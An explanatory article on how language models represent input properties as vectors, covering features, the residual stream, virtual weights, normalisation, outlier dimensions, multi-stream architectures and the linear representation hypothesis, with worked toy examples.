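# How language models store properties of their input as vectors

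## Tokens, vectors and what counts as a feature

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. It does this entirely through arithmetic on lists of numbers. These numbers carry information about grammar, meaning and subject matter. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to establish which numbers carry which information and how the network uses it. Its basic object of study is the feature, which is roughly a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "plural noun" or "text in French".

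The unfinished sentence "The dogs behind the fence" should continue with a plural verb, such as "are" or "bark", because its subject is "dogs". A model that used only the last word, the singular noun "fence", would get the verb wrong. To get it right, the model has to carry the information that the subject is plural from the second word to the position where it predicts the sixth.

### From text to scores

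The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is typically one token, while a rare word may take several. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds a fixed vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. One can also picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, and large models use thousands of dimensions.

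Most of the calculations below are dot products. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (2, 1) · (3, −1) = 6 − 1 = 5. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. If one vector has length one, the dot product measures how far the other extends in its direction.

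The five embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position keeps one running vector, its residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position it can draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to mix a third set of vectors, the "values" (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021, *Deep Learning for AI*). The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response.

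In a made-up model, each vector has three numbers. The first is positive if the subject is plural and negative if it is singular, the second records whether a verb is due, and the third records whether the text concerns barriers. At the last position, the residual stream starts as the embedding of "fence", (0, 0, 1). An attention head copies the plural from "dogs" by adding (2, 0, 0), and a neuron responds to the end of the noun phrase by adding (0, 1, 0). The stream is now (2, 1, 1).

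The final step is the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of that vector with the stream gives the token's score, or logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises the number e to each logit and divides by the sum of the results, an operation known as the softmax. With a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability |
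|---|---|---|---|
| are | (1, 0.5, 0) | 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 | 91% |
| is | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −2 + 0.5 + 0 = −1.5 | 2% |
| gate | (0, −1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 | 7% |

Without the attention head's contribution, the residual stream would hold (0, 1, 1), and "are" and "is" would tie at 0.5. Unlike in this toy example, a single entry of a real model's residual stream shouldn't be expected to mean anything by itself. A property usually corresponds to a direction that spans many entries.

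### From chosen properties to learned ones

The word "feature" was in use before networks learned their own features. For decades, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), anyone who built a pattern-recognition system had to design a feature extractor, a procedure that turned raw data such as pixels into a list of informative numbers. A learning component, often a simple classifier, took that list as input. For the fence sentence, an engineer might have written rules that find the subject and record a 1 if it has a plural ending and a 0 if it doesn't. Those rules would have handled the hard part, finding the subject, and the classifier would only have had to learn that a 1 favours "are".

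Early neural networks had the same division of labour. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, point out that in the perceptron, a network of the 1960s, people had fixed the incoming connections of the "feature analysers" by hand, so training could not change how the network represented its input. Their procedure, back-propagation, calculates how the error at the output would change with each connection strength (weight) in every layer, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what the units between input and output should respond to, and training leads them to respond to whatever helps the network produce the right output.

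In the best-known early demonstration, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network to complete facts of the form "Colin has-aunt ?" about two twelve-person families, one English and one Italian, with identical family trees. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input made no two people more alike than any other two. These input units fed a group of six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 possible facts, three of the six tracked properties that Hinton had not supplied. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation (with the middle generation at an intermediate value), and a third tracked the branch of the family.

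None of the six units tracked a person's sex, which seems odd for a task about relationships such as aunt and nephew. Hinton thinks this is probably because the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, which makes the first person's sex redundant. Of the four facts held back from training, the network got all four right in one run and three in another. Four cases are a small test, but they do rule out a learner that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs, which would have done badly because the held-back pairs of people had never occurred together in training.

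*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the general idea its standard form. In a local representation each thing has its own unit, whereas in a distributed one each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. The advantage of a distributed representation is that the network generalises automatically. If a network stores chimpanzees and gorillas as similar patterns and then learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights also make it more likely to infer that gorillas like onions.

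Learned features took another quarter of a century to replace designed ones. The turning point in computer vision was the 2012 ImageNet competition, where a deep network almost halved the error rate for sorting photographs into a thousand classes. Bengio and colleagues write that the field then quickly abandoned its hand-engineered methods.

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported a striking early result for language, found in the word embeddings of a model trained only to predict words. Like a present-day model, it had a lookup table at the input and a matrix with a softmax at the output, but the layers between them were different. In the lookup table, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to the vector for "queen". For grammatical number, the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples"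 was roughly the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars". A model needs this kind of difference between singular and plural to continue "The dogs behind the fence" correctly.

These steps are only partly regular. On 8,000 grammatical analogies of the type "year is to years as law is to what?", the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time overall and 29.2% of the time for nouns. Guessing would have scored a small fraction of one percent. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) notes that in the famous example, the nearest vector should be "queen" if one excludes the words in the question. Without that exclusion, the nearest vector is often "king".

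The unembedding is the old simple classifier, with one class per token and one list of weights per class, and its feature vector is the residual stream at the last layer. The difference is that training set the weights of the extractor and the classifier together, only to predict the next token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) conclude in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model will learn a distinction if it helps predict the next token and will never learn one that makes no difference to that prediction. Hinton's family trees are a small example, in which representing a person's generation helped prediction and representing their sex did not. Knowing whether a subject is plural helps predict English text, so we can expect a language model to keep track of it.

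### What counts as a feature

When a network learns which properties to represent, researchers have to find out what it learned. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tried to do this neuron by neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They proposed, while acknowledging that the claim was speculative, that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Often a single neuron was enough to represent a feature. Their strongest example was a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to a curved edge at one orientation. When an image that activated one detector was rotated, that detector's response weakened and the next one's grew. The team also built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, based on their account of how the originals worked, and these behaved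 much like the originals. However, another neuron in the same network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which are hard to describe as one property.

Definitions of a feature differ on whether that cat-and-car neuron represents one. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning any single number that can be computed from the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) object in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this is too broad, because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as it does "cat" and "car", even though "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two features.

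A feature could instead be defined as a property a person would name. This definition fits most published examples, since people found and labelled them, but it excludes anything humans have not thought of yet. Elhage and colleagues would still want to count a chemical structure unknown to biologists if AlphaFold, the protein-folding network, had learned to detect it. Their working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron results from the network having too few neurons. They concede that the definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply because checking it means training the larger network.

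A feature can also be defined as a variable that the network's own computation uses. Beckmann and Queloz come close to this definition when they describe a feature as a task-relevant dimension along which the model learns to tell inputs apart. People who say they want to understand how a model works probably have this sense in mind. It is also the hardest to apply, because one must already know a good deal about the computation to say what its variables are, and the same computation may allow more than one description.

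Many researchers also use "feature" for any direction their tool returns. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations, which are the numbers or vectors that parts of the model produce on a given input. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Beckmann and Queloz note an ongoing debate about whether the directions it finds are the model's own or partly artefacts of the method.

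These definitions can pick out different things in the same model. For example, a model might handle verb agreement through a single quantity that is high whenever "are" should be more likely than "is". A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations might return a direction for "several animals", while a linguist might look for the property "the subject is a plural noun".

| Input | Subject is a plural noun (a person's label) | "Are" should beat "is" (the model's variable) | Several animals (the tool's direction) |
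|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs behind the fence | high | high | high |
| The cars behind the fence | high | high | low |
| You, said to one person | low | high | low |
| The herd behind the fence (American usage) | low | low | high |

All three are high on the first input, so an experimenter who tested only sentences about dogs and cats could not tell which of them they had found. The other rows distinguish them. The large-network definition has no column because applying it would require a network that nobody has trained, and a big enough one might have a neuron for each. Which definition matters depends on the purpose. Only the middle column is useful for predicting what the model will write after "You".

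Researchers mainly use four kinds of experiment to distinguish such candidates. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. For example, researchers can collect the vectors at the last word of many sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is plural, train the classifier on these examples, and test it on new sentences. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

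Ablation means removing a component or a direction from the activations to see what the model can no longer do. If removing a direction also removes the model's preference for "are", the model depended on that direction, at least in the sentences tested.

Activation patching replaces part of an activation with the same part from a run on another input. For example, one might run the model on "The dog behind the fence", insert one attention head's output from that run into a run on "The dogs behind the fence", and check whether "is" becomes more likely than "are" as the next word.

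Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Anthropic amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then turned every conversation to the bridge, and named it when a user asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

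## How layers read from and write to the residual stream

The model's own layers change the residual stream as steering does, by addition. Take one token position and call its embedding x₀. If the attention heads in layer k add aₖ, and the MLP, working from the updated stream, adds mₖ, the stream after that layer is

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

The same equation holds for xₖ₋₁, so one can substitute it in and keep going until only the embedding is left:

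xₙ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

At any depth, the vector is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each aₖ is a sum with one term per attention head. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues made this sum the basis for studying language models. In their account, the stream does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate only through it.

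### Reading, writing and virtual weights

A neuron reads from the residual stream by taking the dot product of the stream with its fixed input weights, and writes to it by adding a scaled copy of its output vector. Attention heads read and write through matrices, which amounts to taking many dot products and adding many scaled output vectors at once.

Suppose a made-up model has four numbers in its stream, where the first axis stands for the word itself and the second for "plural". The word "dogs" enters as (2, 0, 0, 0). A neuron in the first layer has input weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and a threshold of 1. It reads 2, which is 1 above the threshold, so its activation is 1 and it adds (0, 1.5, 0, 0) to the stream, which becomes (2, 1.5, 0, 0). Ten layers later, a neuron with input weights (0, 1, 0, 0) reads 1.5. It would read the same number even if the layers in between had written to the third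 and fourth axes.

That 1.5 is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector with the later neuron's input weights, so one can compute it without running the model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call such a number a virtual weight. The model doesn't store it, but it acts like a connection between two neurons that are ten layers apart. For whole layers, the virtual weights are the later layer's input matrix multiplied by the earlier layer's output matrix. Virtual weights also connect the embedding to the unembedding. This direct path uses only the current token, so it can only favour tokens that often come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack" or, at the end of the example sentence, whatever usually follows "fence".

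A virtual weight covers only the direct part of an effect. The first neuron may also affect the one in layer eleven indirectly, through a neuron in layer five, and the virtual weight between them leaves that out. Some virtual weights may also be accidental. A later post in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* discusses "interference weights", which arise because many components share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so their output and input vectors overlap a little even where the resulting connection is useless or harmful to the model.

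In 2021 the team had no method for extracting features, so it described what an attention head does through the eigenvalues of matrices. (An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies it.) If the matrix that maps tokens seen to tokens predicted has mostly positive eigenvalues, seeing a token tends to raise that token's score, which suggests that the head copies. Chris Olah restated this in terms of features in an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). A copying head reads a feature X and writes "say X", while another kind of head reads X and writes "the previous token was X". Olah expects that the written feature's direction will often be a linear transformation of the original. If so, "plural" at the position of "dogs" and "the subject is plural" at the position of "fence" may be different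 directions in the stream, and a probe trained on one could miss the other.

### Limited room

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which is few compared with the number of components that use it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers. Directions can overlap slightly to make room, which is the subject of a later section. Embeddings and unembeddings also leave some room, since they were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions in the larger models the researchers examined.

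Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. In the made-up model, a neuron with input weights (0, 1, 0, 0) and output vector (0, −1, 0, 0) would read the 1.5 and write −1.5, leaving nothing on the "plural" axis. The 2021 paper reports hints of such "memory management". Some neurons have output vectors that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read there. This evidence comes from weights and does not settle why the neurons do this. Such a neuron could be freeing space, or it could be removing a property only in contexts where the property turns out to be wrong.

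Attention heads can avoid interfering with each other more easily, because each one works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that some pairs of heads use far fewer. They mainly studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with a 768-dimensional stream and 64 dimensions per head. Earlier research had identified heads that work together to predict "Mary" after text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Some heads respond to the repeated name, "inhibition heads" in later layers pass on which name to avoid, and a "mover head" then copies the other name.

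The 2021 paper proposed a composition score for how strongly one head's output feeds another's input, which compares the size of the product of the two heads' matrices with the sizes of the originals. Merullo and colleagues found this score too noisy to tell the known pairs from random ones. They then split each head's matrix by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of pieces that each read along one direction and write along one direction. The known connections stood out when they scored these pieces separately. One of the 64 pieces of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average piece for its connection to the mover head. The channel from the inhibition heads to the mover head needed one dimension per head, and a channel from a repeated-name head to the inhibition heads needed two. They also looked for a similar channel in a third kind of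 connection, where one head's output determines which positions a later head's keys match, but did not find one.

Deleting the single best piece from one inhibition head generally cut the mover head's preference for attending to the right name by 7 to 14%, though for one of the four heads it made little difference. Scaling the piece up or down could also switch the mover head's attention between the first and second names, whatever the names were, so the channel carries the position of the name to avoid rather than the name itself. Replacing the signal in the channel with the one from a sentence where the other name was right cut the model's average preference for the original right name by 97.5%, but switched its answer in only 35% of cases. A vector that other researchers had optimised for this purpose switched the answer in 45%.

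The same channel seems to limit how well the model handles lists. In one test, a prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. With three objects, GPT-2 small was right 64% of the time. Merullo and colleagues varied the inhibition signal along three dimensions, one from each of three heads, and found that different regions of this space made the mover head attend to different items in the list. When they set the signal to the region for the correct item, accuracy rose to 86%. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. Choosing the right region required knowing the answer, so the gain shows what the later layers can do with a good signal but doesn't provide a way to make the model better at lists.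 Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the score can't be calculated in the same way for two of the three kinds of connection between heads.

### Normalisation

The calculations so far have left out normalisation. In the usual current design, the model makes a normalised copy of the stream before every read. It divides the vector by its root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. An older version, layer normalisation, also subtracts the average entry first. Only the reading layer receives the normalised copy, so the stream itself keeps its size.

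In the made-up model, with all the learned constants set to 1, the neuron that writes "plural" is unaffected because (2, 0, 0, 0) has a root-mean-square size of √(4/4) = 1. After that write, the stream is (2, 1.5, 0, 0) and its size is √(6.25/4) = 1.25, so the later neuron reads 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 for "plural" instead of 1.5. If another component then writes (0, 0, 1, 0), which is unrelated to grammatical number, the size rises to √(7.25/4) ≈ 1.35 and the later neuron reads about 1.11 for "plural".

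In real models this effect builds up with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits Heimersheim and Turner with observing that the residual stream vector grows exponentially in length from layer to layer in several models. If the size in the example grew tenfold, from 1.25 to 12.5, later layers would read the original "plural" as 0.12 unless another layer wrote it again. Early writes therefore fade even when nothing erases them, and a late layer has to write longer vectors to have the same influence. The output matrices do grow with depth at a similar rate.

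### Is the stream linear?

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the stream as having a "deeply linear structure". Researchers often cite this linearity as a reason to trust steering, as well as lenses that apply the unembedding to the vector in a middle layer. John Hewitt objects to that inference in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, and asks what the stream is linear with respect to. It is linear in the outputs of the layers, each of which enters the sum with a weight of 1. If one adds a vector v at layer 5, however, every later layer receives a different input and computes a different output. The stream at layer 20 then does not change in the simple, predictable way it would if those layers were linear, mainly because of normalisation and the non-linear response of the neurons.

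The made-up model supports his claim. If we add (0, 0, 4, 0) to the stream before the first neuron reads it, the stream becomes (2, 0, 4, 0). The added vector is zero on the axis that the neuron reads, but it raises the stream's size to about 2.24, so the neuron reads 2/2.24 ≈ 0.89. That is below the threshold, so the neuron never writes "plural". The later stream is therefore (2, 0, 4, 0), not the (2, 1.5, 4, 0) we would get by adding the vector to the original later stream.

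Hewitt also argues that the sum is trivial, because a network without residual connections is linear in its layers' outputs too, with a weight of 1 on the most recent output and 0 on all the others. This is algebraically correct, but in such a network an early output reaches layer 20 only if every layer in between passes it on. A residual stream keeps the early output in the sum, so layer 20 can read it directly. Virtual weights between distant layers depend on this direct access.

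In models that normalise only before the MLP reads from the residual stream, as those in the 2021 paper do, the MLP's output is exactly a linear combination of its neurons' output vectors, though the activations that weight those vectors depend non-linearly on the input. Hewitt also argues that the output is not such a combination, because his equation for the MLP normalises the output before adding it to the stream. This argument applies only to models that normalise the output in this way.

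Hewitt accepts that layers update the stream by addition, and that the last step is log-linear, meaning that the logarithms of the output probabilities are a linear function of the final normalised vector, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. He also accepts that adding vectors often changes behaviour in the intended way, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to additions. But he objects to treating the architecture as a guarantee that a lens or steering vector will work, and thinks each one should be judged by its own results.

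That seems right, and the 2021 account mostly still holds, because it relies on linearity in a narrower way. For a given input, normalisation divides the whole vector by one number. Once the model has run, that number is known, and one can split what a layer reads into exact contributions from earlier writes. In the example, the first neuron contributes all of the 1.11 for "plural", and the unrelated write only changes the divisor. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues fold the fixed parts of normalisation into the neighbouring weights and treat the division as a rescaling that varies with the input. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers. The contributions also describe only the run that took place. To find out what would have happened without the first neuron, one has to remove it and run the later layers again.

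### Whether the axes mean anything

The made-up model has an axis for "plural" for convenience, but the equations give no reason to expect one in a real model. Layers use the stream only through dot products and additions, and rotating the stream and every input and output vector in the same way doesn't affect how these work. In the example, rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees turns (2, 1.5) into about (0.35, 2.47) and the input weights (0, 1) into about (−0.71, 0.71), but their dot product is still 1.5. The rotated model would write the same text, although neither of its first two numbers now means "plural". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues therefore described the stream as having no "privileged basis", and expected single coordinates to be no more meaningful than random directions.

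In real models, a few coordinates stand out more than they would if each feature pointed in a random direction, which would spread its strength over all the coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few of these "outlier" coordinates in BERT, an early language model from Google, significantly disrupted its performance, although this changed less than 0.0001% of its parameters. Tim Dettmers later reported that in large models certain coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other.

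*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause of outlier dimensions in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them out of 1,280 dimensions. As a more general test, the researchers measured kurtosis, which reflects how much of a distribution lies in extreme values and equals 3 for a bell curve. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The real values were far higher, but they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations.

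They then removed possible causes one at a time. Normalisation with a separate learned constant for each coordinate treats the axes as special, but a model with a single shared constant also had outliers. Rotating a finished model barely changed its performance, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned as well as the original. These results counted against the possibility that rounding errors made it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights during training. Adam sets the step size for each weight separately, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

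Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent it stayed around 0, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) used Adam but calculated its step sizes in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) reviews this kind of evidence and concludes that the extreme values are mostly by-products of the optimiser. This is compatible with the damage in BERT, because a trained model can depend on its outliers even though a model trained differently would do just as well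 without them.

The axes are partly special, but large values in a few coordinates don't by themselves make coordinates readable. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes the stronger claim that coordinates are readable, based on seven models of language, images and sound. He ran each token in the vocabulary by itself through each language model, took 50 example tokens for a category such as animals, and noted which coordinates usually had the same sign for those tokens but not for others. He then scored every token by how many of those signs it matched. Across 175 categories, a random member outscored a random non-member 97 to 99% of the time, and flipping a category's signs while the model ran suppressed the concept.

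Two things weaken the case that features lie along the axes. First, a trained probe cut the rate of wrong rankings from about 1.9% to 0.03%, which is a large gain if one needs to find rare tokens in a big vocabulary, although Nalagatla stresses that the score rose by only 0.018, from 0.981 to 0.9997. Second, signs would carry a lot of information in any coordinates. After a random rotation, the sign of each coordinate shows which side of a random plane the vector is on, and hundreds of these signs determine its direction fairly well. A high score from counting signs is therefore consistent with both axis-aligned features and features in arbitrary directions. Repeating the count on rotated activations would distinguish the two, since only axis-aligned features should become harder to read. The best single coordinate for a category scored only 0.77 to 0.84 on average, so even on Nalagatla's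 account a feature is usually a pattern over many coordinates.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes a different kind of special direction. It is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict, so it changes with the prediction. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the differences between prompts were organised by how close they lay to this direction. The proposal doesn't conflict with the rotation argument, because rotating the model would also rotate its unembedding vectors.

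### Replacing the single stream

Some recent models replace the single residual stream with an alternative such as hyper-connections, which give each token position several parallel streams, typically four. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, computes one output as usual, and adds that output to each stream with a different weight. At every layer, the model also mixes the streams using a small matrix. All these weights depend partly on the input. The DeepSeek paper *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mixing accounts for most of the benefit, 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss.

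In this design, an early layer's output reaches later layers multiplied by every mixing matrix on the way. Xie and colleagues found that in a model with 27 billion parameters these products could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and training became unstable. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Mixing can then move a signal between streams but can't change its total across them. Suppose the value for "plural" is 1.5 in the first of two streams and 0 in the second, and each stream keeps 90% of its content and passes 10% to the other. After one layer the values are 1.35 and 0.15, and after two they are 1.23 and 0.27. Both approach 0.75, and their sum stays at 1.5. With four streams, the method adds 6.7% to training time.

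Released models use this design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a series built on mHC. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four streams that changes how strongly layers write back, because repeated amplification had been producing outliers in deep layers. Calculating a virtual weight between two layers in such a model requires including the mixing matrices between them. These matrices vary with the input, so the virtual weight does too.

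It is less clear how much the extra streams matter once a model is trained. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. The researchers trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, deleted two streams at a time, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the output probabilities this undid. After they deleted streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid 75 to 81% of the change, so these streams hold much of the same information. After they deleted streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67%. The model passed a check of factual knowledge on just 65 of 21,919 prompts, so a more capable one might divide information among its streams differently.

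*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that the streams often mix very little after an early stage, while both the signal and the interpretable features gather in one dominant stream. The single-stream account may still be a good approximation for models like these. That could change, because the paper also found that starting the streams off differently from one another weakened this dominance and improved performance.

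Attention Residuals, a design from the developers of the Kimi models, departs further from the original equations. Its purpose is to counter the fading of early writes in a growing stream, which the Kimi team calls dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Each layer receives its own weighted sum of the embedding and all the earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the equation, which in simplified notation is

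input to step n = w₀x₀ + w₁o₁ + … + wₙ₋₁oₙ₋₁

where each o is the output of one earlier attention or MLP step. Each step has a learned query vector, and the model computes the weights as an attention head does, with the normalised earlier outputs as keys. The query is fixed after training, but the outputs depend on the text, so the weights do too.

In the made-up model, the embedding (2, 0, 0, 0), the "plural" write (0, 1.5, 0, 0) and the unrelated write (0, 0, 1, 0) would now be separate items. A step that gives them weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 reads "plural" as about 1.97 after normalisation, while one with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 reads it as about 0.19. Under plain addition, both would read 1.11. A property can therefore be prominent in one layer's input and almost absent from the next layer's, even though no component erased it. Researchers who know the weights can still divide a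 layer's input exactly into each item's contribution, but they now have to specify which layer's input a probe or steering vector applies to.

The full version uses a lot of memory because the model has to store every earlier output, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains. A version that uses less memory adds outputs together in blocks and applies the weights to the block totals. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight outputs, which come from four layers with one attention step and one MLP step each. Within a block, the layers still add to a running sum as in the original equations.

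## The shape of a stored property: directions, circles and curves

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each property has its own direction, and a model records the property by adding a vector in that direction to the residual stream. The toy models so far have followed this rule. For example, adding (2, 0, 0) recorded a plural subject. In real models, some properties follow the rule closely, while the vectors for others lie on a circle or a curve.

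### Two conditions for linearity

*Toy Models of Superposition* defined a linear representation as one in which features correspond to directions. In an Anthropic note of July 2024, Chris Olah wrote that this definition had run two claims together. The first is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two conditions:

- **Composition as addition:** the model represents several features at once by adding up their separate vectors.
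- **Intensity as scaling:** a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction.

The second claim is that every feature is one-dimensional. Olah thinks the first claim matters much more. If some features need several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if features don't add and scale, researchers will have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

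A feature can meet both conditions without having a single direction. For example, a model could store the day of the week in a plane, where the angle gives the day and the length gives the strength. If Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is about 51 degrees further round at (0.62, 0.78), then (2, 0) is a strong Monday and (0.5, 0) is a weak one. The model can add either to what it stores about grammatical number on other axes. Olah describes each point on such a shape as lying on a ray from zero, and each ray as being like a one-dimensional feature for one particular value. Training a probe for "Monday" would therefore give a single direction, even though the feature takes up a plane.

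*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute because any feature that fails the test can be excluded from the "some". The survey proposes that every claim of linearity should name a model, a place in it, a feature and a set of inputs, and should state whether the feature is merely readable there or the model also uses it.

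One example of why the choice of feature matters comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. We would expect this if the network stores ownership along one direction and whose turn it is along another. A piece is white if it is mine and white is moving, or if it is yours and black is moving, and a single dot product can't compute this combination.

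### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis an influential formal version. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation in the unembedding if the differences between the paired vectors all point the same way. This makes it easy to read. Logits are dot products, so for a final vector x and unembedding vectors u,

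logit("are") − logit("is") = x · (u_are − u_is)

If the difference between the vectors for "were" and "was" is parallel to the difference between those for "are" and "is", we can use a single direction to determine which word in either pair the model gives a higher probability.

Changing a concept may take a different vector. To make the verb plural without affecting its tense, one has to add a vector that has a positive dot product with the number direction and a dot product of zero with the tense direction. The number direction itself may fail this test. The following made-up model has two versions:

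| Word | Vector in version 1 | Vector in version 2 | Logit in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 |
| is | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| were | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| was | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | −3 |

The final vector is (2, 1) in version 1 and (2, −1) in version 2. The logits are identical, so a training objective that depends only on the output probabilities does not favor either version. In version 1, the directions for "plural" and "present tense" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. In version 2, they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Adding (1, 0) to the final vector in version 2 raises "are" by 2 relative to both "is" and "were". Adding (1, −1) instead raises "are" by 2 relative to "is" without changing it relative to "were".

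Ordinary angles between concepts can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of version. Park and colleagues replace the dot product with a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate it from C, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which measures how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how much the entries vary together. The new product of a and b is aᵀC⁻¹b. In version 2, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the new product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is zero. Multiplying by C⁻¹ also turns the direction that reads a concept into the direction that changes it. Here it turns the reading direction (1, 0) into (1, −1), which changes number and leaves tense alone.

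They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the difference within a word pair aligned with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. After "Long live the", the model's top choice was "king". As the researchers added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the top choice and "king" dropped out of the top five.

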